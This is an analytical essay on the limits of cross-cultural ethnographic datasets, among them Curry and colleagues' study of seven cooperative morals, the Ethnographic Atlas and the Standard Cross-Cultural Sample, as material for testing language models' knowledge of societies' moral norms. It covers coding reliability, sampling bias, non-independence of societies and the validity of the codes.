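The two authors and the third coder agreed on dividing resources in 1,241 of 1,426 paragraphs (87 per cent, the same as their overall rate), marking it absent in 1,219 and present in 22. But the two authors found it in only 59 paragraphs (4.1 per cent), and the third coder in 170 (11.9 per cent). Because the behaviour is so rare, two people marking paragraphs at random at those rates would agree 0.041 × 0.119 + 0.959 × 0.881 = 84.9 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.870 − 0.849) / (1 − 0.849), or .14.

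This discrepancy arose because the third coder had counted sharing in general, whereas the codebook required people to divide something in order to settle or prevent a dispute. The three coders discussed this and the other discrepancies until they agreed on everything. The final table has 17 paragraphs on dividing resources, fewer than the 22 on which both sides had originally agreed, so the coders must also have dropped some undisputed cases during the discussion.

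The coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgement of the behaviour, and no paragraph received a 1 from one side and a −1 from the other. The sign of the codes is therefore much more reliable than their number. However, the third coder saw only the paragraphs that the two authors had selected, and the authors knew what they hoped to find. If the authors overlooked a counterexample among the 2,034 paragraphs they set aside, the third coder could not have caught it.

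### What the 60 societies showed

The final data came from 761 paragraphs and contained 962 observations of moral valence, of which 961 were positive. The exception was an ethnographer's report that the Chuuk of Micronesia admire a person who steals openly, because it shows dominance and a lack of fear. Curry and colleagues interpret this as one cooperative value, the display of strength, overriding another. Seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk as approving of respect for property, so no society as a whole was an exception.

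The number of morals found per society ranged from one to seven, with an average of 4.4, and tended to be higher for societies with more paragraphs in the archive (r = .43). The table shows only one moral each for the Somali and the Khasi of north-east India, but this doesn't establish that either people lacks the other six, because a blank means only that the coders found no statement. Curry and colleagues attribute "much of the variation" between societies to differences in documentation. That may be right, although a correlation of .43 accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variance. The total number of paragraphs on a society is also a crude measure of how much was written about its morals.

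The seven morals were about equally frequent in all six world regions, but the study had around ten societies per region, so it could have detected only large differences.

The codes also do not show how strongly people held a value or which value took priority when two conflicted. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies differed a good deal in their priorities. Some put family before the group and others the group before family, and some imposed an overwhelming duty of revenge while others put the peace of the group first. They found 18 further passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, half of them involving family and group, but the sources presented these as dilemmas without describing either value as bad.

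### The published comments

*Current Anthropology* published the article with four comments and a reply. The economist Herbert Gintis welcomed the results as support for his work, in which people get satisfaction from following social rules and will punish rule-breakers even when doing so harms their own interests. The other commenters accepted most of the data but questioned the theory.

The main objection was that morality is wider than cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed to the treatment of the dead and to sex, and thought it implausible that people outraged by a man having sex with a pig are objecting to a bad cooperator. He also argued that hitting someone is a basic moral offence everywhere. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also psychologists, cited the Indian ban on killing cows, which they said has caused hunger without regulating any social interaction. The philosopher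 David Wong added that moral ideals guide people in living a worthwhile life as well as in getting along with others. Confucian rituals, for example, express respect, but people also admire them for their beauty.

Curry and colleagues replied that people judge harm by its context, condemning assault but approving of punishment and self-defence. They suggested that much of sexual morality is about cooperation, with infidelity as a breach of contract and seducing someone's partner as a kind of theft. They said the ban on killing cows may exist because people see the cow as a mother, a badge of group identity, a benefactor owed gratitude or a sign of wealth. They conceded to Wong that a fulfilling life includes more than cooperation, but they do not count the rest as moral.

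Bloom had asked what would falsify the theory, and this reply does not make that any clearer. If any of four explanations can account for a taboo, it is hard to think of a taboo that would count as evidence against the theory. The 961 positive observations cannot settle the dispute, because the coders looked only for behaviours that the theory already classes as cooperative.

Smith and Kurzban also noted that most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, although saving five seems to be the larger benefit. Curry and colleagues answered that evolved moral strategies work as rules, without calculating the consequences each time. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with their claim that people condemn a cooperative act only when it obstructs a larger one, which seems to require comparing outcomes. Their explanation of the Chuuk exception also depends on one value outweighing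 another.

The subjects that the seven categories leave out matter most for testing language models. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a later review, objects that the theory neglects disgust, which the rival moral foundations theory covers under purity. Judgements about sex and purity may well vary more than judgements about cooperation. The supplement by Curry and colleagues cites a reanalysis of World Values Survey data from about 90 countries, in which differences between countries accounted for 9 per cent of the variance in answers on cooperative matters such as lying and 22 per cent on reproductive matters such as homosexuality. A study of the seven cooperative behaviours therefore covers a part of morality where one would expect societies to agree.

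### Counting words in 256 societies

The study stopped at 60 societies partly because hand-coding is slow. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the coding to the rest of the archive with a dictionary that a computer can apply. They started in 2020, before the release of ChatGPT, by listing words for keeping or breaking each of the seven kinds of rule, and five colleagues contributed more. The team then added related words from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, and deleted the ones that did not fit.

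The finished dictionary has about 3,000 entries in 14 lists, with one list of virtues and one of vices for each kind of cooperation. "Fealty" counts towards deference, for example, and "split the difference" towards fairness. A few entries are odd, such as "paternoster" (the Lord's Prayer), which is listed as a family virtue, presumably because it begins like "paternal". The same list includes "clan", which an ethnographer may use many times in a paragraph without any moral meaning.

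Alfano and colleagues applied the dictionary to 9,653 paragraphs indexed under Ethics, from 256 societies, and calculated what percentage of each paragraph's words belonged to each kind of cooperation. Family words made up 0.92 per cent of the average paragraph and fairness words 0.04 per cent. Scores differed only slightly between world regions, which accounted for at most about 6 per cent of the variation, and even less between ways of making a living, such as herding and farming.

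The researchers checked the dictionary method against the earlier hand codes on 2,436 paragraphs. For family, the hand-coders had found a moral judgement in 138 of these. The dictionary method detected 110 of the 138 but also flagged 469 other paragraphs, so fewer than one in five of its detections were correct. Its accuracy was 80 per cent, whereas a program that never detected anything would have reached 94 per cent. Its balanced accuracy was also about 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for such a program, so the word counts carry some information. Kappa ranged from .08 for fairness to .25 for family.

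These false alarms inflate the results for whole societies. In the original 60 societies, the method found fairness in 58 per cent, while the hand-coders found it in 15 per cent. Alfano and colleagues argue that the error should be about the same in the other 196 societies, so the true frequency of the seven morals there is close to that in the first 60. This is reasonable as a rough estimate. But the method found each of the seven less often in the additional societies (reciprocity in 69 per cent, against 88 per cent in the first 60), and without hand codes for those societies nobody can tell whether the difference comes from their morals or their documentation.

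A more basic limitation is that the dictionary cannot detect moral valence. As Alfano and colleagues acknowledge, a sentence that calls helping one's family good would receive the same score as one that calls it bad. The larger study shows that ethnographers of many societies wrote about these subjects, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence that the societies approved of the behaviours.

The passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves are more informative on that point. They include several more cases of admired theft. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other as a mark of self-reliance. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of bravery, and regard healers as their heroes. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as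 competition between cooperative values. That explanation fits the Bedouin raiders, whose theft displays courage, better than it fits the !Kung, who by this report do not admire bravery, although the theory predicts that people will.

Ethnographers disagree about reciprocity among the Navajo. One wrote that the Navajo expect every debt to be repaid, and another that they give help freely and recognise no moral duty to return it. A coder who read only one of these books would have confidently recorded the Navajo position without knowing about the conflicting account.

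### Items with only one answer

A researcher could turn the 962 hand-coded observations into a quiz for language models, with questions such as "Do the Bemba regard respect for elders as good or bad?" A model with no information about the Bemba would score 99.9 per cent by answering "good" every time.

The measures that usually expose a model that always gives the same answer are of little help here. Balanced accuracy would correctly score this model at 50 per cent, but half of the score would depend on a single paragraph about theft among the Chuuk. If the researcher combined the paragraphs into one value per society, that paragraph would disappear too, leaving no "bad" answers to include in the average. Pattern accuracy would be undefined, because a correlation requires variation in the measured values. The quiz could detect only a model that was badly wrong, for instance one that assumed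 remote peoples approve of theft.

Asking which of the seven morals each society has would produce more varied answers, but it would not be a better test. The blanks in the table partly reflect how much ethnographers wrote, so a model could score well by guessing which societies have fuller sources. For example, it could guess that the sources on the Libyan Bedouin, who have all seven morals in the table, are fuller than those on the Khasi.

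### Variables that do vary

Societies can agree on a broad value and still disagree about what it requires. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. Both players favoured fairness, but the one who did more work thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to the work, while the other preferred equal shares.

Revenge shows how a broad category can hide such a disagreement. The codebook lists both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise as examples of reciprocity. A society that demands revenge and one that prefers an apology can therefore receive the same positive code. The revenge variable in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample separates them. Of the 80 societies with a value, D-PLACE lists 48 that prescribe revenge, 17 that neither prescribe nor forbid it and 15 that forbid it. Among the 48 that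 prescribe it, 18 value payment as much as revenge and 14 allow retaliation only against the culprit.

Curry and colleagues cite this variable and several others in their review of earlier evidence, where they use the totals to show that people widely approve of cooperation. For a test of models, the societies on the other side of each total are just as important. The last column gives the score of a model that always chose the commoner of two answers:

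| Coded variable | Societies | Score for a constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the ethnic group is middle to high | 45 of 86 | 52% |
| Kin-group vengeance is legitimate | 90 of 168 | 54% |
| Revenge is prescribed | 48 of 80 | 60% |
| Loyalty to the wider society is moderate to especially high | 60 of 84 | 71% |
| Rules explicitly prohibit incest | 33 of 129 | 74% |
| Private property is recognised | 70 of 84 | 83% |
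| Loyalty to the local community is moderate to especially high | 77 of 83 | 93% |

The variable numbers in the published article should be checked against the codebook before use, because the article lists V704 for both revenge and private property, while revenge is variable 1774 in D-PLACE. The other numbers it lists are V778 (loyalty to the local community), V779 (loyalty to the wider society), V1771 (loyalty to the ethnic group) and V2008 (kin-group vengeance).

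Similar variables can also give different impressions of the same norm. Revenge is prescribed in 60 per cent of the societies coded for it, while kin-group vengeance is a moral imperative in only 38 of 168, or 23 per cent. The two variables cover different sets of societies, and the first concerns a duty on the injured person, while the second concerns a duty on his whole kin group. A model's answer to a loosely worded question about revenge could be correct under one variable but not the other.

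Several of the variables in the table are not really about moral judgements. The loyalty variables rate how loyal people are, not whether they think loyalty is right. The property variable records whether an institution exists. A society without an explicit rule against incest may still abhor it, and may never have needed to state the rule. Revenge and kin-group vengeance are the clearest moral norms in the table, but they cover almost the same subject.

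A broader set of codes rates how strongly adults in 182 societies teach children traits such as obedience, honesty, generosity and fortitude. Curry and colleagues summarise the typical rating as between "somewhat" and "moderately strongly", with some differences between the sexes. Because the ratings are graded, they can distinguish between societies that all approve of a trait. However, adults do not always expect of one another what they teach children.

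## Which societies are in the ethnographic record

All of these codes describe peoples who left their own writings or whom literate outsiders reached. For much of anthropology's history, colonial rule largely determined which peoples those outsiders could reach. The University of Oxford's *School of Anthropology and Museum Ethnography* acknowledges, in an account of its own past, that colonial domination gave anthropologists access to the peoples they studied in Africa, Asia, the Americas and the Pacific. From the 1930s, British colonial administrations also helped pay for research and training, hoping to govern more effectively.

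Edward Evans-Pritchard's 1940 book about the Nuer of southern Sudan is among the most famous accounts of how a people without a government handles feuds. He could do the research only because the colonial government, which was having trouble "pacifying" the Nuer at the time, authorised it. Neighbouring peoples who gave officials less trouble may have attracted less attention.

Convenience also influenced which societies were studied. Early fieldworkers often found lodgings through a colonial official, missionary or businessman, according to ROTEL's *Traditional Ethnographic Approaches*, a chapter of an open textbook. This presumably favoured peoples who lived near a mission or government station. In North America, many anthropologists hurried to record peoples whose way of life they expected to disappear. But Murdock and White explain that their maps are sparse along the eastern seaboards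 of Brazil and the United States because most of the indigenous cultures there disappeared before anyone recorded them.

Wars and foreign policy changed where research money went. During the Second World War, the Human Relations Area Files gave the American military information on local populations, and occupying forces received pamphlets on people's values and beliefs, according to *A Limited Defense of Demographic Cultures* (2021). After the war, the United States greatly expanded university programmes on regions where its influence was growing (*Who Gets to Study Whom?*, SAPIENS).

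A thoroughly described people can also be missing from the tables because the compilers could not read the descriptions. Murdock and White tried to choose the best-described societies regardless of the ethnographer's language, and their principal authorities include 16 native speakers of French, 16 of German and nine of Russian or another Slavic language. But they left out early dynastic China because neither of them knew Chinese. The Ethnographic Atlas has a similar gap for the former Soviet Union. Giuliano and Nunn report that the Russian researchers who later filled part of this gap blamed it on the language of the sources.

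### Drawing the samples

Murdock compiled the Atlas from his own reading, not by randomly sampling a list of the world's societies. Lowes (2020), in *Ethnographic and Field Data in Historical Economics*, calls its coverage "almost certainly non-random" and suggests that it depended on how much information was available about a group and how accessible and prominent the group was. The weakest part is Europe. Miśta (2022), in *Representativeness and Cultural Variation of Ethnic Groups from the Former Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth*, quotes Murdock's admission that he had no special competence there and that his selection was small, unrepresentative and arbitrary. The Atlas has no entry for the Poles, and its entries for the Ukrainians and the Belarusians each rest on a single unpublished source.

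The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample was an attempt at a better sample. Murdock first grouped adjoining societies whose cultures were so alike that no world sample should contain two of them. He then combined these groups into 200 "sampling provinces", within which languages and customs still suggested some shared history. He and White took one society from nearly every province. They dropped 14 provinces that closely resembled others and two, Ancient Egypt and Tasmania, where they could not tie the descriptions to one place and date. They also split two provinces in half, which brought the total to 186 societies.

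They usually chose the society with the best ethnographic coverage in each province. Sometimes they preferred one with an unusual language, economy or political system, or one that already had a file in the Human Relations Area Files.

The 60-society Probability Sample, which Curry and colleagues used, also takes one society from each of a set of world areas, but the archive's staff drew at random only from well-documented societies. Each society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable and varied material, and at least one professionally trained ethnographer had to have lived there for more than a year with a working knowledge of the language.

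The random draw prevents the compilers' preferences from determining which candidates are chosen, but the sample still excludes societies that failed the page count. It is also not a probability sample in the full statistical sense. White (1990) points out in *Sampling and Samples* that you cannot calculate how much societies vary within an area from a single case, and the usual margins of error require that figure. The same problem applies to his own sample of 186 societies, and he considers neither design clearly more representative.

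### Who is missing

The two larger tables are lopsided in different ways. Lowes counts about 527 African groups among the 1,265 in the Atlas, or 42 per cent. Taking one society per province removes most of that surplus, and sub-Saharan Africa has only 15 per cent of the places in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. The Americas do much better:

| Region | Societies | Stateless | In large states |
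|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 28 | 8 | 5 |
| Circum-Mediterranean (including Europe) | 28 | 1 | 14 |
| East Eurasia | 34 | 11 | 11 |
| Insular Pacific | 31 | 13 | 1 |
| North America | 33 | 23 | 1 |
| South and Central America | 32 | 23 | 2 |
| Total | 186 | 79 | 34 |

Of the 186 societies, 65 are in the Americas. Nearly all of these are indigenous peoples, whose descendants make up less than one per cent of the people alive today. The Han Chinese, who number more than a billion, have one entry. In 79 of the societies, no political authority extended beyond the local community, and 45 lived mainly by gathering, hunting or fishing. These proportions suit a sample meant to cover the variety of human societies, but they are very different from those of the world's population today.

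The dates are just as concentrated. Murdock and White assigned 143 of the 186 societies to a year between 1851 and 1950. They generally chose the earliest period with a satisfactory description, to limit the influence of European contact.

They excluded the Belgians, Dutch, English, French, Germans, Italians, Portuguese and Spaniards altogether for the same reason, since the peoples these nations had ruled or converted would already reflect their cultures to some degree. Murdock had included the English, the Danes and a few other western Europeans in an earlier sample, but left them out of the Atlas, where many of their entries would have been blank. Giuliano and Nunn add them back in one version of their database.

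These exclusions limit what the coded records can show about a model's leanings. Eriksson and colleagues found that the default profiles of the models they tested were close to the profiles the same models produced for English-speaking countries. The nearest thing to such a country in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample is Ireland in 1932. Researchers can therefore use the sample to test whether a model describes one small-scale society's norms more accurately than another's, but not whether it describes English norms more accurately than either.

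### Galton's problem

The Huron and the Iroquois were neighbours in the north-east of North America and spoke related languages. Suppose a table records both as accepting gifts in compensation for a killing. They probably inherited this custom from common ancestors, or one people learned it from the other, rather than each developing it separately. If so, the table has two rows for a single historical case. The statistician Francis Galton raised this objection in 1889, warning that some tribes in a comparison might be copies of one original.

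In a test of language models, the difficulty affects the model's score as well as the record. A model that has learned only a vague generalization that peoples around the Great Lakes accepted payment will answer correctly for both the Huron and the Iroquois, and one that has learned the wrong generalization will get both wrong. The second answer therefore adds little information about the model.

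The usual first remedy is to choose societies that are spaced apart. Murdock and White treat the Huron and the Iroquois as alternatives for the same province, so their sample contains only the Huron. To measure how well the spacing worked, they arranged the 186 societies in a chain that zigzags across the map, placing each society, as far as possible, between the two it most resembled. They then compared pairs on language, economy, political organisation and rules of descent, scoring each from 0 (essentially the same) to 2 (entirely different).

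Pairs matched at random would average 5.80 out of 8 on this scale. Adjacent societies in the chain averaged 4.18, so they were still noticeably more alike than chance would predict. The corresponding average was 3.28 for 220 societies in the Human Relations Area Files, which were chosen without such spacing. The resemblance decreased with distance along the chain and came close to the chance level only for societies nine places apart. A sample free of shared history would therefore have about 20 societies, which Murdock and White thought too few for reliable correlations. None of the four characteristics is a moral norm, and norms about revenge might spread more or less easily than rules of descent.

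Since spacing alone is not enough, researchers also adjust the statistics, for example by using family trees. Kirby and colleagues linked every society in D-PLACE to a tree of languages, so that a statistical model can account for the greater similarity expected between societies whose languages separated more recently. Agreement between the Huron and the Iroquois then gets little weight compared with agreement between the Huron and the Japanese. Minocher, Duda and Jaeggi (2019) studied marriage in this way, using a tree of human populations that covers all 186 societies of the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample.

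Language trees account better for traits that societies inherit from a common ancestor than for traits they borrow from each other. The Comanche, Pawnee, Omaha and Gros Ventre all lived on the North American plains and hunted bison on horseback, but their languages belong to four different families, so a language tree would treat them as four unrelated cases. This is one reason *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (Evans, Greenhill and colleagues) warns that such methods have pitfalls.

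Spatial controls address the plains example directly, because they account for societies being more alike the closer together they lived. A cruder control adds each society's region or latitude to the analysis, but this can fail to remove much of the resemblance between close neighbours. White recommends repeating the whole analysis within each region, which is easy to do with a language model. If the model beats a simple guess in Africa, the Pacific and South America separately, one lucky regional generalisation cannot explain the result. However, each region has only about 30 societies, and fewer once those with missing codes are excluded.

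These corrections do not always weaken a finding. Agriculture and political organisation above the local community correlated at 0.46 across the full sample. In notes added in 2002, White reported an average correlation of 0.53 for widely spaced subsamples. *Non-Independence of Nations* also cautions against using a single remedy for every case, and says that few published cross-cultural studies try to control for the problem.

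### How many independent cases?

Survey statisticians have a simple formula for the loss of information when cases come in clusters. If n is the number of societies, m the average number in a cluster and r the correlation between members of the same cluster, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Suppose the 186 societies fall into 30 clusters of related or neighbouring peoples, with an average of 6.2 members each, and that r is 0.3. The number of clusters and the correlation are invented for illustration, and the formula assumes that the clusters are about equal in size.

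186 / (1 + 5.2 × 0.3) = 186 / 2.56 ≈ 73

The 186 societies would count as about 73 independent ones. That number would range from 30 if members of a cluster were identical (r = 1) to 186 if they had nothing in common (r = 0). In a test of a model's accuracy, r should measure how strongly the model's successes and failures cluster, which may differ from how strongly the norms themselves cluster.

The number of independent societies can determine whether a model's result is distinguishable from chance. Suppose half the societies answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, and a model predicts 60 per cent of the answers correctly. With 186 independent societies, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 7 points, so the model is doing better than chance. With 73, the margin is about 11 points, so the result could be due to chance.

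Adding more societies from the same clusters adds little information. If all 1,265 societies in the Atlas fell into the same 30 clusters and r stayed at 0.3, they would be worth about 95 independent cases, which is only 22 more for nearly seven times as much coding. Even an unlimited number of societies from these clusters could not raise the total above 100 (30 / 0.3). A researcher with time to code more material would learn more from a few societies in clusters the sample lacks, if ethnographic descriptions of them exist.

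### Counting societies or counting people

The overall score also depends on how societies are weighted. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample includes the Japanese and the Javanese, who today number roughly 120 million and 100 million, and the Hadza of Tanzania and the Toda of southern India, who number perhaps one or two thousand each. On these four societies, a model that is right about only the Japanese and the Javanese scores 50 per cent if each society counts equally, but more than 99.99 per cent if societies are weighted by current population. A model that is right about only the Hadza and the Toda also scores 50 per cent with equal weights, but almost zero with population weights.

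Giuliano and Nunn provide the machinery for counting people. They matched about 7,500 language groups to the societies of the Atlas and its supplements, then used a population map with cells of roughly one square kilometre to estimate how many people speak each language. From this they calculate what share of a country's population has ancestors with a given trait. The same calculation works for a model's score, if the trait is replaced by a correct answer:

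score = Σ (Nₑ / N) × Iₑ

Here Nₑ is the number of living people matched to society e, N is the total number of people, and Iₑ is 1 if the model is right about that society and 0 if it is wrong.

Both ways of counting are reasonable. Counting societies measures how much of the recorded range of human norms a model can report, which matters to anthropologists and to the Hadza. Counting people comes closer to measuring how likely a model is to correctly describe the society of a randomly chosen person, which may matter more to a company with a billion users. But it would also allow that company to ignore the Hadza completely, and it would remove past societies such as the Babylonians from the test.

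But the data can't fully support the second count, which is by person. An answer that is correct for the Javanese of 1954 may be wrong for their grandchildren. Giuliano and Nunn assume that traits pass down roughly as languages do, but a moral norm can change while the language stays the same. The count by person also gives heavy weight to some of the places the Atlas covers least. Miśta notes that one database built in this way matches the Poles to the Czechs, the Ukrainians and the Hutsuls, a highland people of the Carpathians. Tens of millions of people would then count towards a model's score through codes for their neighbours, and some of those codes are based on one unpublished manuscript. The count by society is the safer main figure for coverage, with the count by person as a supplement.

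### Are the well-documented societies also the ones models know?

The preference for well-described societies creates a further difficulty, because language models also learn from written descriptions. The sample includes the Trobriand Islanders as of 1914, when Bronisław Malinowski arrived for nearly four years of fieldwork. His books made them a standard example in anthropology courses, so a model can learn about them from textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopaedias without being trained on the books themselves. A less famous people on a nearby island is missing from the sample and has little written about it online.

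A test on such a sample could badly overstate a model's coverage. Suppose that every province contains five societies, and that a model can report the norm for 70 per cent of the best-described societies in each province but only 30 per cent of the rest. A test that uses only the best-described society from each province would put coverage at 70 per cent, whereas coverage of all the societies is (70 + 4 × 30) / 5 = 38 per cent.

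The size of the effect is unknown, because no study appears to have compared the amount of ethnography on each society with the amount of training text about it. The nearest evidence concerns food, clothing and similar topics. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) traces what the open model OLMo-7B wrote about 110 cultures back to its training text. The model gave more answers with specific, memorised items for cultures that appeared often in that text, and no such answers for some that appeared rarely. It also tended to mention extremely common items whichever culture the prompt named.

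*CULTURE-GEN* (2024) reports a moderate-to-strong link between how often a culture appears alongside a topic in training text and how many different items a model associates with that culture. Its 24 correlations, covering three models and eight topics, support this less than the description suggests, since 17 are negative and all lie between −0.35 and 0.35. Frequency in the training text probably matters, but counting the different items a model mentions seems a poor way to detect its effect.

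There is also some reason to expect a smaller overlap. The full texts in eHRAF require an institutional licence, and *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) explains that its researchers could not redistribute them. So the archive is less likely than an open website to be in a model's training text. However, the model may still have been trained on other copies of the same books, or on the many summaries of them.

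Researchers could measure the overlap by choosing a model with public training text and comparing the number of passages about each society with its number of pages in eHRAF. Counting names would not be enough, since the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample includes peoples called the Creek, the Slave, the Fur and the Omaha, and these names have other common meanings. A quicker check would use Murdock and White's 1969 finding that the Human Relations Area Files had usable files on 120 of the sample's 186 societies. If a model did much better on those 120 than on the other 66, that would suggest that its score depended on how well a society is documented. Equal scores would be only weak evidence against this, because even the 66 are among the best-described peoples in their parts of the world.

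## How far the codes can be trusted

The archive can hold a thousand pages on a society and the tables can still have wrong values for it, because coders copy the ethnographer's mistakes. Checking whether coders agree doesn't catch these mistakes. The agreement figures for the 60-society study measure how often two coders drew the same conclusion from a passage, and if the ethnographer misunderstood what people told him, both coders will repeat the misunderstanding.

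### Observers, informants and dates

Bahrami-Rad, Becker and Henrich (2021), in *Tabulated nonsense?*, note that the Atlas's information on each society comes from a few ethnographers at most, who were typically male and European. When a society had only one observer, there are no independent accounts to help offset his mistakes or fill in what he overlooked. Some mistakes may also be similar across societies. If male ethnographers heard more from men than from women, the Atlas will overrepresent men's views of marriage and obedience in every region, and adding more societies will not remove this bias.

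The observer depends in turn on the people who talk to him. In 1968 the anthropologist Fredrik Barth went to live among the Baktaman of New Guinea, a group of 183 people. Whitehouse (2024) recounts in *Against interpretive exclusivism* that the Baktaman passed on religious knowledge through successive grades of a male cult, whose rituals were secret and taboo to discuss. Barth went through parts of the initiation. A visitor who had spoken only to women, or to men in the lowest grade, would presumably have described the religion differently.

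A table of codes records only one value per society for each variable, so it can hide disagreement within a society. If 55 per cent of a people's adults considered revenge a duty and 45 per cent considered it a crime, an ethnographer might well report a duty, and the society would then get the same code as one where everyone agreed. A model that answered "opinion was divided" would be marked wrong even though its answer was more accurate.

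The codes also depend on when each society was described. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, object that the Atlas and the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample treat societies as fixed in an "ethnographic present". Many entries rely on old summaries of accounts from the time of contact, or on fieldwork among peoples already under colonial rule. Colonial rule makes norms about violence especially hard to establish. If revenge is coded as "forbidden" in a society where a colonial court hanged avengers, people may have stopped believing in revenge, merely stopped practising it, or told a European visitor that they had.

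These errors don't necessarily lower a language model's score. A model that learned from the same books will repeat the ethnographer's mistake, and the test will mark it correct. A high score therefore shows that the model agrees with the ethnographic record, but we need separate evidence that the record describes the society accurately.

### Checking the Atlas against descendants

The ideal check on the codes would be a survey of each society from when the ethnographer was there, but none exists. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues instead used the Demographic and Health Surveys, which have interviewed women in developing countries since 1984. They matched respondents to Atlas societies by language, which gave them 791,086 people in 43 countries, descended from 317 societies. They looked for every survey question with a counterpart in the ethnographic tables and tested all twelve they found, so they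 could not pick only the ones that agreed with the tables.

For eleven of the twelve, they estimated how strongly the code for a respondent's ancestral society predicted her own answer. Each figure below is the change associated with a one standard deviation (SD) increase in the historical variable, except for wife-beating, where the figure compares societies in which it was common with the rest. "Points" are percentage points, and the average for all respondents follows in brackets.

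| Historical variable | What respondents reported | Change | Societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples live with the husband's kin | The same | +0.8 points (6.7%) | 310 |
| Couples live with the wife's kin | The same | +0.2 points (4.8%) | 310 |
| Men have several wives | Being in such a marriage | +2.1 points (29.1%) | 272 |
| Reliance on herding | Owning animals | +4.2 points (58.2%) | 240 |
| Reliance on agriculture | Owning farmland | +0.4 points (62.4%), not significant | 236 |
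| Length of taboo on sex after childbirth | Length of abstinence | +0.12 SD | 85 |
| Age at weaning | Length of breastfeeding | +0.003 SD, not significant | 40 |
| Insistence on virginity | Calling virginity important | +0.8 points (92.5%) | 24 |
| Preference for sons | The same | +0.036 SD | 19 |
| Wife-beating is common | Violence from a partner | +4.4 points (27.4%) | 16 |
| Age gap between spouses | The same | +0.12 SD | 14 |

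The twelfth variable was location. Half of the respondents with known coordinates lived within 168 kilometres of the centre of their ancestral homeland.

Some of these effects are larger than they look. A 0.8-point increase in the rate of living with the husband's kin is about an eighth of the average rate. Women within a society also differ a good deal, and no code for the whole society could predict those differences.

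The weak results have several possible explanations. Owning land is only one aspect of relying on agriculture, and farming has changed. For weaning, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues suggest that breastfeeding practices changed or that male ethnographers could not make informed guesses. The second suggestion fits poorly with the result for abstinence after childbirth, which the ethnographers evidently got roughly right even though it is at least as private. Nearly everyone in the surveys called virginity important, so the codes had little variation to predict. The association for virginity also loses statistical significance once the calculation allows for similarities among respondents from the same country.

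For most variables, the researchers compared respondents only with others in the same country, so that differences between countries could not produce the result. They could not do this for the last three variables in the table, which are based on very few societies.

Most of the twelve variables are not moral norms. Where couples live, how they make a living and how many wives a man has are practices that people may or may not judge morally. The wife-beating variable records how common it was, not whether anyone approved. A preference for sons is a wish. The taboo on sex after childbirth is a rule, but the surveys measured only whether women abstained. Insistence on virginity is the only variable that is clearly a moral judgement in both the tables and the surveys, and its result is among the weakest. None of the twelve concerns revenge, theft or loyalty.

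Bahrami-Rad and colleagues argue that their associations are a lower bound on the value of the historical accounts, since societies have changed in the meantime. A little algebra shows why. Let a be the correlation between the codes and the practices as they really were, and p the correlation between those practices and today's. If the ethnographers' errors are unrelated to today's practices, then:

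correlation between codes and today's practices = a × p

Because p cannot be more than 1, a must be at least as large as the observed correlation. But we can't tell from a weak correlation whether a or p is low. A correlation of 0.24 could come from good codes and a lot of change (0.8 × 0.3) or from poor codes and little change (0.3 × 0.8).

The assumption about errors can also fail. An ethnographer who knew little about a people may have written down what was typical of the region. If the region still differs from others today, his guess will correlate with modern answers even though it contains no information about that people.

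A test of language models also needs the individual codes to be accurate, not just correlated with modern answers, because it marks each answer against a single society's code. If "yes" and "no" were equally common and a quarter of the codes were flipped at random, the correlation with modern answers would still be half as strong as before, but a perfectly informed model would score only 75 per cent. The validation is therefore good evidence that the Atlas contains useful information, but it gives little basis for estimating how many of its codes are wrong.

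### What a blank means

Many codes are missing. According to Klemp, the average variable lacks a value for about 24 per cent of societies in the Atlas and about 44 per cent in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. The revenge variable has more missing values than most, with 106.

Societies with blanks probably differ from the rest, since ethnographers are more likely to write about feuds than about their absence. Suppose that 50 of 100 societies demand revenge, and that ethnographers discuss the subject for 40 of those 50 but for only 20 of the others. A researcher who ignores the blanks will overestimate the share of societies that demand revenge at 67 per cent (40 of 60), while one who counts every blank as a "no" will underestimate it at 40 per cent.

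For the real variable, 48 of the 80 coded societies (60 per cent) prescribe revenge. If none of the 106 uncoded societies did, the share in the whole sample would be 26 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 83 per cent. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but only assumptions about the uncoded societies can narrow the range.

### The dispute over moralizing gods

The result of one of the best-known studies based on coded history depended on how the study treated blank entries. It tested the "Big Gods" hypothesis, which holds that belief in gods who punish people for wronging one another helped strangers cooperate and so allowed societies to grow large. If the hypothesis is right, growth should speed up after such a belief appears.

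In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) tested this with the Seshat databank. They used data on 414 polities from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They combined 51 measures of social complexity into a single score, from 0 for the simplest society in the data to 1 for Qing China in about 1900. They also coded whether people believed in a high god who enforces morality, or in broader supernatural punishment, such as karma, for breaches of fairness, reciprocity or group loyalty.

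Twelve regions had complexity scores from both before and after the first evidence of belief in moralizing gods. On average, complexity rose more than five times faster before that point than after it. In ten of the twelve, the beliefs appeared within a century of the score passing 0.6, which corresponds roughly to a population of one million. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that large societies came first. They acknowledged that older beliefs might have left no trace, but thought this unlikely because in nine of the regions written records began an average of 400 years before the first evidence of moralizing gods.

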